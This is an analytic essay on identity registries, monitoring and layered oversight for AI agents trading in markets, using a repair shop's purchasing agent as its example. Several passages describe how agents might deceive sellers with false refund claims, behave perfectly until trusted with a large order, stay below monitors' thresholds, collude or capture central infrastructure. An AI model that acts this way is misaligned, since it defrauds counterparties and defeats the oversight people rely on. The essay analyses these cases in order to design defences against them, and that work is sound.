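A counterparty can have an agent traced without learning its owner's name. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design for this from a workshop that brought together 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. It uses pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which are codes that mean nothing to outsiders but that a registry can connect to a legal person. "Pairwise" normally means that each counterparty sees a different code. For the repair shop's purchasing agent, the system could work as follows:

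1. The shop's owner proves their identity to an independent registry and registers the agent.
2. The registry issues the codes. One seller knows the agent as K7 and another knows it as Q2, and only the registry's records connect both codes to the shop.
3. When the agent places an order, the seller decides how much to check. It can ignore the code, confirm that the code is valid, or ask for parts of the agent's profile, such as which model it runs on and how much it may spend.
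4. The agent claims that a chain arrived broken. The seller opens the returned box, finds an intact chain, and sends the registry the code and the evidence.
5. A neutral third party holds the sensitive records in escrow. If due legal process establishes that the agent caused harm, it releases as much as the case requires. A court might learn the owner's name while the seller simply gets its money back.

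The registry keeps the records, like the judge in the law merchant model, and traders decide when to consult them, so a seller of inner tubes need not slow down every sale with a check. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start with existing and proposed protocols, without a new law or public body.

The design works well when the chain is intact and the seller can prove that this agent sent the email. The agent would have to sign its messages with a secret key, because otherwise anyone who learned the code K7 could write in its name. A complete trace therefore has to link the action to the agent and the agent to its owner. Even then, the registered owner may be someone who was paid to lend their name.

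Small claims are harder to handle because nobody will go to court over $4. Pairwise codes also make the pattern harder to find, since 300 sellers who compared notes would see 300 different buyers. Only the registry could tell that all the complaints concern one shop. It would have to count complaints by owner automatically and investigate when an owner gets far more complaints than its number of orders would explain. The codes would still hide the shop's name from sellers, but the registry would have become a central monitor.

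Agents can also split into versions, make identical copies of themselves or merge, and some may exist for only 20 milliseconds. A registry could make every copy inherit the link to the owner. That would be enough to assign responsibility, but an investigator would need separate IDs and logs to find out which copy lied.

### Dividing the registry's knowledge

The operator of a registry that holds both owners' names and their pseudonyms could identify anyone, even without court approval. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system China has built that divides this information between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security holds each person's verified identity, and the State Information Center holds the record of which agents belong to each pseudonym. Neither agency can link a person to their agents on its own. Sellers and platforms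 see neither set of records, and an authority must compel both agencies to trace an owner.

The researchers, some of whom work for agencies that run the system, acknowledge that its main weakness is that the barrier is administrative, so a state that can give orders to both agencies can identify anyone. They argue that having to approach two agencies at least leaves a record. That record protects an owner only if someone independent of the state can read it and object. This may be a safeguard in a country with strong courts, but elsewhere the design mostly protects owners from companies.

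*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* also argues more broadly that watching an agent closely, giving it a bad rating or restricting what it can do may all be worthwhile, but an injured person has someone to sue only if the act can be reliably traced to a legal person. This is persuasive for the pedestrian with a serious injury, but much less so for the seller who lost $4, because a right to sue over that amount is worthless and a warning to other sellers might be useful.

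Designers must separately choose whether an agent identifies itself by signing once per session, once per request or once per message. More frequent signatures make it easier to prove who did what, but they give each service a more detailed history of the agent. The Chinese system uses one signed proof per request at services that demand accountability. This helps enforcement because a cancelled credential stops working at the agent's next request.

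### Google DeepMind's four layers

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed much broader systems, in which identity is only one component. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from the idea of a sandbox economy, a set of digital markets where agents trade with one another. The sandbox is more permeable when events inside it can more easily affect the human economy. The researchers expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless people deliberately design something else. A crash caused by agents could then spread to the human economy, much as trading algorithms contributed to the sudden fall in American share prices in 2010.

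Their oversight system is a mixed design with three levels. Automated monitors check activity as it happens and flag anything suspicious. Automated adjudicators can then freeze a payment or account while they gather evidence, and human experts decide the difficult cases. If the repair shop's agent tried to send its whole balance to a stranger, a temporary freeze could prevent the loss before a person reviewed the case. A freeze could also stop an honest shop from paying for an urgent order, so owners would need a quick way to appeal.

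Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, add a more ambitious aim. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, might first emerge from a network of more limited agents that share out work. No developer could test such a "patchwork" before release, because no developer would have built it. They propose four layers of defence:

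- *Market design* sets the rules of trade. Agents need an identity linked to a legal owner, put up deposits for important work and build reputations. Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop trading if activity suddenly surges.
- *Baseline agent safety* sets conditions for entry. Each agent must resist manipulation, shut down when an authorised person tells it to, and run in its own restricted environment.
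- *Monitoring and oversight* looks for trouble that the rules did not anticipate, with real-time tracking, independent human overseers, simulated attacks and tools for reconstructing incidents.
- *Regulation* adds liability, insurance, common standards and limits on how much power any group of agents can gather.

The four layers are useful together only if they tend to fail in different cases. If each missed 20% of frauds independently, 0.16% would get past all four. But if every layer relied on the same identity register, a thief with a stolen identity might pass them all.

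### Whether central oversight is possible

*Distributional AGI Safety* warns that centralised oversight of large multi-agent systems may be impossible because of the "problem of many hands": when many agents each contribute a little to a harm, it is hard to say which of them is accountable. For example, if one agent finds a supplier, another negotiates and a third pays, the fault may lie in what they passed to one another.

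This is a good argument that attribution will be hard, but local observers would struggle with it too, since each sees only one of the parties involved. Central monitors already detect misconduct in tens of millions of sessions when one company controls the logs. The four layers also have many centralized parts, including a single identity directory and the ability to halt a whole market, and the paper accepts that some central enforcement is necessary. The warning is most convincing as a claim that no single body can understand and judge every transaction.

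In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) give more practical reasons. They think central registries of agents' skills and past work are unlikely to scale, and that a central coordinator would be both a bottleneck and a single point of failure. They propose instead that each agent monitor the agents it hires. Suppose the shop's agent hires a delivery agent, which hires a warehouse agent. The delivery agent checks the warehouse agent's work and sends the shop's agent a signed report. The shop's agent then judges whether the delivery agent is a competent checker. Each agent is liable to the one that hired it.

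That spreads the work and resembles how builders answer for their subcontractors. But errors accumulate in long chains. If each report is accurate 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, all five reports in a chain of five will be accurate only 77% of the time. The design also gives the delivery agent a reason to conceal the warehouse agent's mistakes, because it would be liable for them. The paper suggests that a trusted third party could certify an agent's monitoring, which would make the checking partly central again.

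### Lighter checks for trusted agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes giving agents more autonomy as they build a good record, because checking every agent equally is wasteful. An agent with a poor or short record would face spending limits and mandatory oversight, while one with an excellent record would work with little intervention.

The rule is good at filtering out careless agents but not patient cheats. Suppose 10,000 new agents join a market, of which 100 are careless and ten intend to behave perfectly until someone trusts them with a large order. After a hundred small orders, the checks have removed all the careless agents, but the ten cheats remain among the other 9,900. A patient cheat is as likely as an honest agent to complete a small order cleanly, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds that an agent is a cheat rather than honest stay the same however many small orders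 it completes.

The rule also adds to the temptation to cheat that comes with a good reputation. Under the earlier deposit formula, a newcomer with $190 of future business at stake, a $50 order limit and a 50% chance of detection needs no deposit. If a good record raises the limit to $5,000 and lighter checks cut the chance of detection to 10%, the agent needs a deposit of $49,810. Even if trust made its future business worth ten times as much, it would still need $48,100.

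Tomašev and his co-authors recognise part of the problem, noting that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. Like *AgentReputation*, they would replace the single score with separate credentials, so success with $20 orders would be little evidence of the agent's fitness for $5,000 ones. They also propose giving agents permission for high-stakes work only when they need it and only for that task, with human approval where appropriate. If someone verified every $5,000 order before payment and so caught every fraud, the deposit would fall to $4,810.

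Another remedy is to cancel an agent's permissions as soon as its reputation drops or its behaviour looks suspicious. This limits a series of thefts but comes too late to stop a single large one. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds that monitors should keep some triggers secret and change them, as financial auditors do, because agents will otherwise learn to stay just below the threshold. Random checks on trusted agents would serve the same purpose.

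These changes make the rule more defensible, since a good record on small orders then earns lighter checks only on small orders. The lighter checks should also end when the agent changes. An owner can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the agent's name, along with a reputation earned using the old model. The agent profile that Hadfield and colleagues propose lists the models behind the agent, and a registry could reduce the agent's privileges when that list changes. An owner who changed only the agent's instructions in order to cheat would not trigger this reduction.

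### The case against a strong centre

The most familiar objection to a powerful central monitor is that it would enable surveillance. A record of every purchase by every agent would reveal people's illnesses, debts and plans, and a leak could expose millions of people. Firms would also worry about the trade secrets in their agents' logs.

The failure of a single centre can also affect everyone at once. If the only identity registry went offline, honest agents across the economy might be unable to trade until someone repaired it. An attacker who altered its records could let criminals pass as trusted customers.

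Whoever runs the centre may gain power over competitors. Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* describes how a company could favour certain agents, such as by delivering their messages sooner or secretly exempting them from measures against bots. The temptation is greatest if the company also sells its own agents. It could even refuse to recognise rivals' IDs and call this a security measure. Chan saw no evidence of such favouritism when he wrote, but recommended that governments watch for it. *Distributional AGI Safety* also warns that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central infrastructure and turn it against its purpose.

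Cryptography can reduce the surveillance. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Virtual Agent Economies* gives the example of an agent that proves it can afford a purchase without disclosing its budget. Monitors can also work with less data. Chan suggests that companies pool anonymised records of agents' behaviour to look for signs of large-scale failure, such as one hidden instruction hijacking several firms' agents. Pooling them would probably detect an attack on 500 customers without identifying any of them, but it would help less in catching one dishonest shop, because an investigator would eventually need to identify the shop.

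Using several registries avoids a single point of failure and lets owners switch if one treats them badly. Governments could also create a regulatory market, in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to check agents. But because owners choose and pay their registry, some registries may compete for customers by vetting them lightly, as TRUSTe seems to have done with websites.

Audits are the usual answer to that. Outside auditors could test a registry with false applications and see how many it accepts. Developers could also publish more of what their own monitors find. Hadfield and colleagues propose "model deployment cards", regular reports on how models behave in use, with figures on misuse, escape attempts and collusion between agents. Some details could go only to auditors or regulators. Such reports would show whether problems are growing, but a company that searched badly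 would report few problems. Auditors would therefore need to see how the company searched as well as what it found.

### When offenders move on

Dividing power among many registries creates a different problem, because an owner expelled from one marketplace can move to another. Suppose twenty marketplaces each expel an owner after three proven frauds but share no records. A dishonest owner can commit sixty frauds before being expelled from all of them. With a shared list of expelled owners, the limit is three. Privacy tools can make this worse. Using a fresh proof for each dealing hides an owner's habits from advertisers, but it hides the owner's pattern of claims from sellers just as effectively.

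The marketplaces could solve this by sharing only proven offences, rather than all their records, and letting an agent prove that its owner is in good standing without revealing who the owner is. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes similar proofs that an agent belongs to a particular group, such as the residents of a town. The scheme would keep expelled owners out while revealing little about everyone else. But one wrong decision would exclude an honest shop from all twenty marketplaces, so a shared list needs a right of appeal and an expiry date.

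It also needs a way to tell when two accounts belong to the same person. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that registration alone does not stop one operator from running many agents that look independent. Systems that verify unique humans, for instance by scanning their eyes, do not work for software that anyone can copy almost for free. The paper finds that no current standard guarantees that agents are distinct. A marketplace that wants to count independent opinions should count owners instead of agents. This requires binding each agent to its owner's identity, and operators could still use straw owners and shell companies.

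Offenders can also leave the supervised markets. Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on agents' access to payments could push them towards less regulated systems, particularly cryptocurrencies, where transactions are hard to reverse and often anonymous. Some proposals would make it illegal to trade with unregistered agents. Such a ban would deter ordinary shops, but criminals would ignore it, and a hobbyist who runs an agent at home could break the law by forgetting to register it.

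A mixed design could keep most judgement local. Sellers would inspect the goods, registries would connect complaints to owners, and a shared list would include only serious, proven offences. Sellers would also have to report how their investigations ended, as banks would in the feedback loop that BIS proposed after Project Hertha. The remaining difficulty is funding. Chan expects companies to build tools that make agents more useful to their own customers, and to invest less in those that protect everyone else. The United States created its council to monitor risks across the financial system only after the 2008 crisis.

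### What exists in late 2026

The best-known attempt at a common standard is the Agent Name Service (ANS), which gives agents names based on internet domains. The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), combined a directory with checks on the agent's owner and tests of whether the agent holds the right secret key. For example, a seller's software can ask the agent to sign a random number, and only an agent with the key can produce a valid signature. The proposal is also an Internet-Draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, so this does not mean the IETF has approved it.

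Agent Name Service (ANS) has since gained institutional support. *Linux Foundation extends DNS to AI agents with new Agent Name Service* (Riley, 2026) reported the first announcement in June. In November the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source software projects, welcomed ANS with the backing of 11 organisations. Developers can already run a version that registers an agent, logs the registration and verifies it, but ANS's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the published specifications as drafts under active development.

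ANS can show a seller that an agent belongs to a certain domain and that its registration is current. This would stop a stranger from impersonating the repair shop's agent. But controlling a domain does not by itself prove who the owner is, and a cheat can buy another domain for a few dollars. Unless the registry also checks the company behind the domain, ANS will help sellers recognise honest agents but won't make it much easier to catch cheats.

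Other projects are at an earlier stage or have released less evidence. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cerf, who wrote about communication between agents in 1988, joined a project in July to build a lasting identity layer for them. China planned to open its national system to the public in the third quarter of 2026. The paper that describes the system appeared before the launch and contains no measurements, but it sets out what a later version will report.

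Some governments are considering letting agents run companies. Argentina's Congress is debating a bill that would give agents a form of legal personhood, and Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues for a public registry of such companies, where a counterparty could verify an agent's signature in milliseconds and trace who owns the company. People could use a company with no assets to avoid liability, so a registry would work better alongside compulsory insurance.

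The amount of testing varies widely:

| Part of the design | State in late 2026 | Evidence on catching or deterring misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Open ratings (ERC-8004) | In service | Measured in use: false ratings are cheap and common |
| Reversal of card payments | In service | Long use by people, little experience with agents |
| Central score combined with local judgement | Tested by BIS for banks | Modest gains on artificial payments |
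| Central enforcer with fines | Tested in simulated markets | Less collusion, unknown rate of false accusations |
| Domain-based names (ANS) | Draft specifications and working software | None published |
| China's divided registry | Built, with launch planned for the third quarter | None published before launch |
| Pairwise codes with escrow | Workshop proposal | None for agents |
| Four layers together | Research proposal | None for the whole system |

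*Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that many of its measures still need development. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised trials on limited tasks, such as managing a university's energy use or a city's delivery vehicles. A trial of refund claims would be just as practical. Researchers could plant a known number of false claims among real ones, then compare sellers, a registry and a combination of the two by how many false claims they detect and how many honest buyers they accuse.

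Designing agent infrastructure is somewhat urgent because infrastructure is hard to replace once it is widely used. The internet still directs traffic with a system that lets any network claim to offer a route to any other. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it offline around the world. Engineers have since designed a version that verifies such claims, but Chan and colleagues report that networks have been slow to adopt it.
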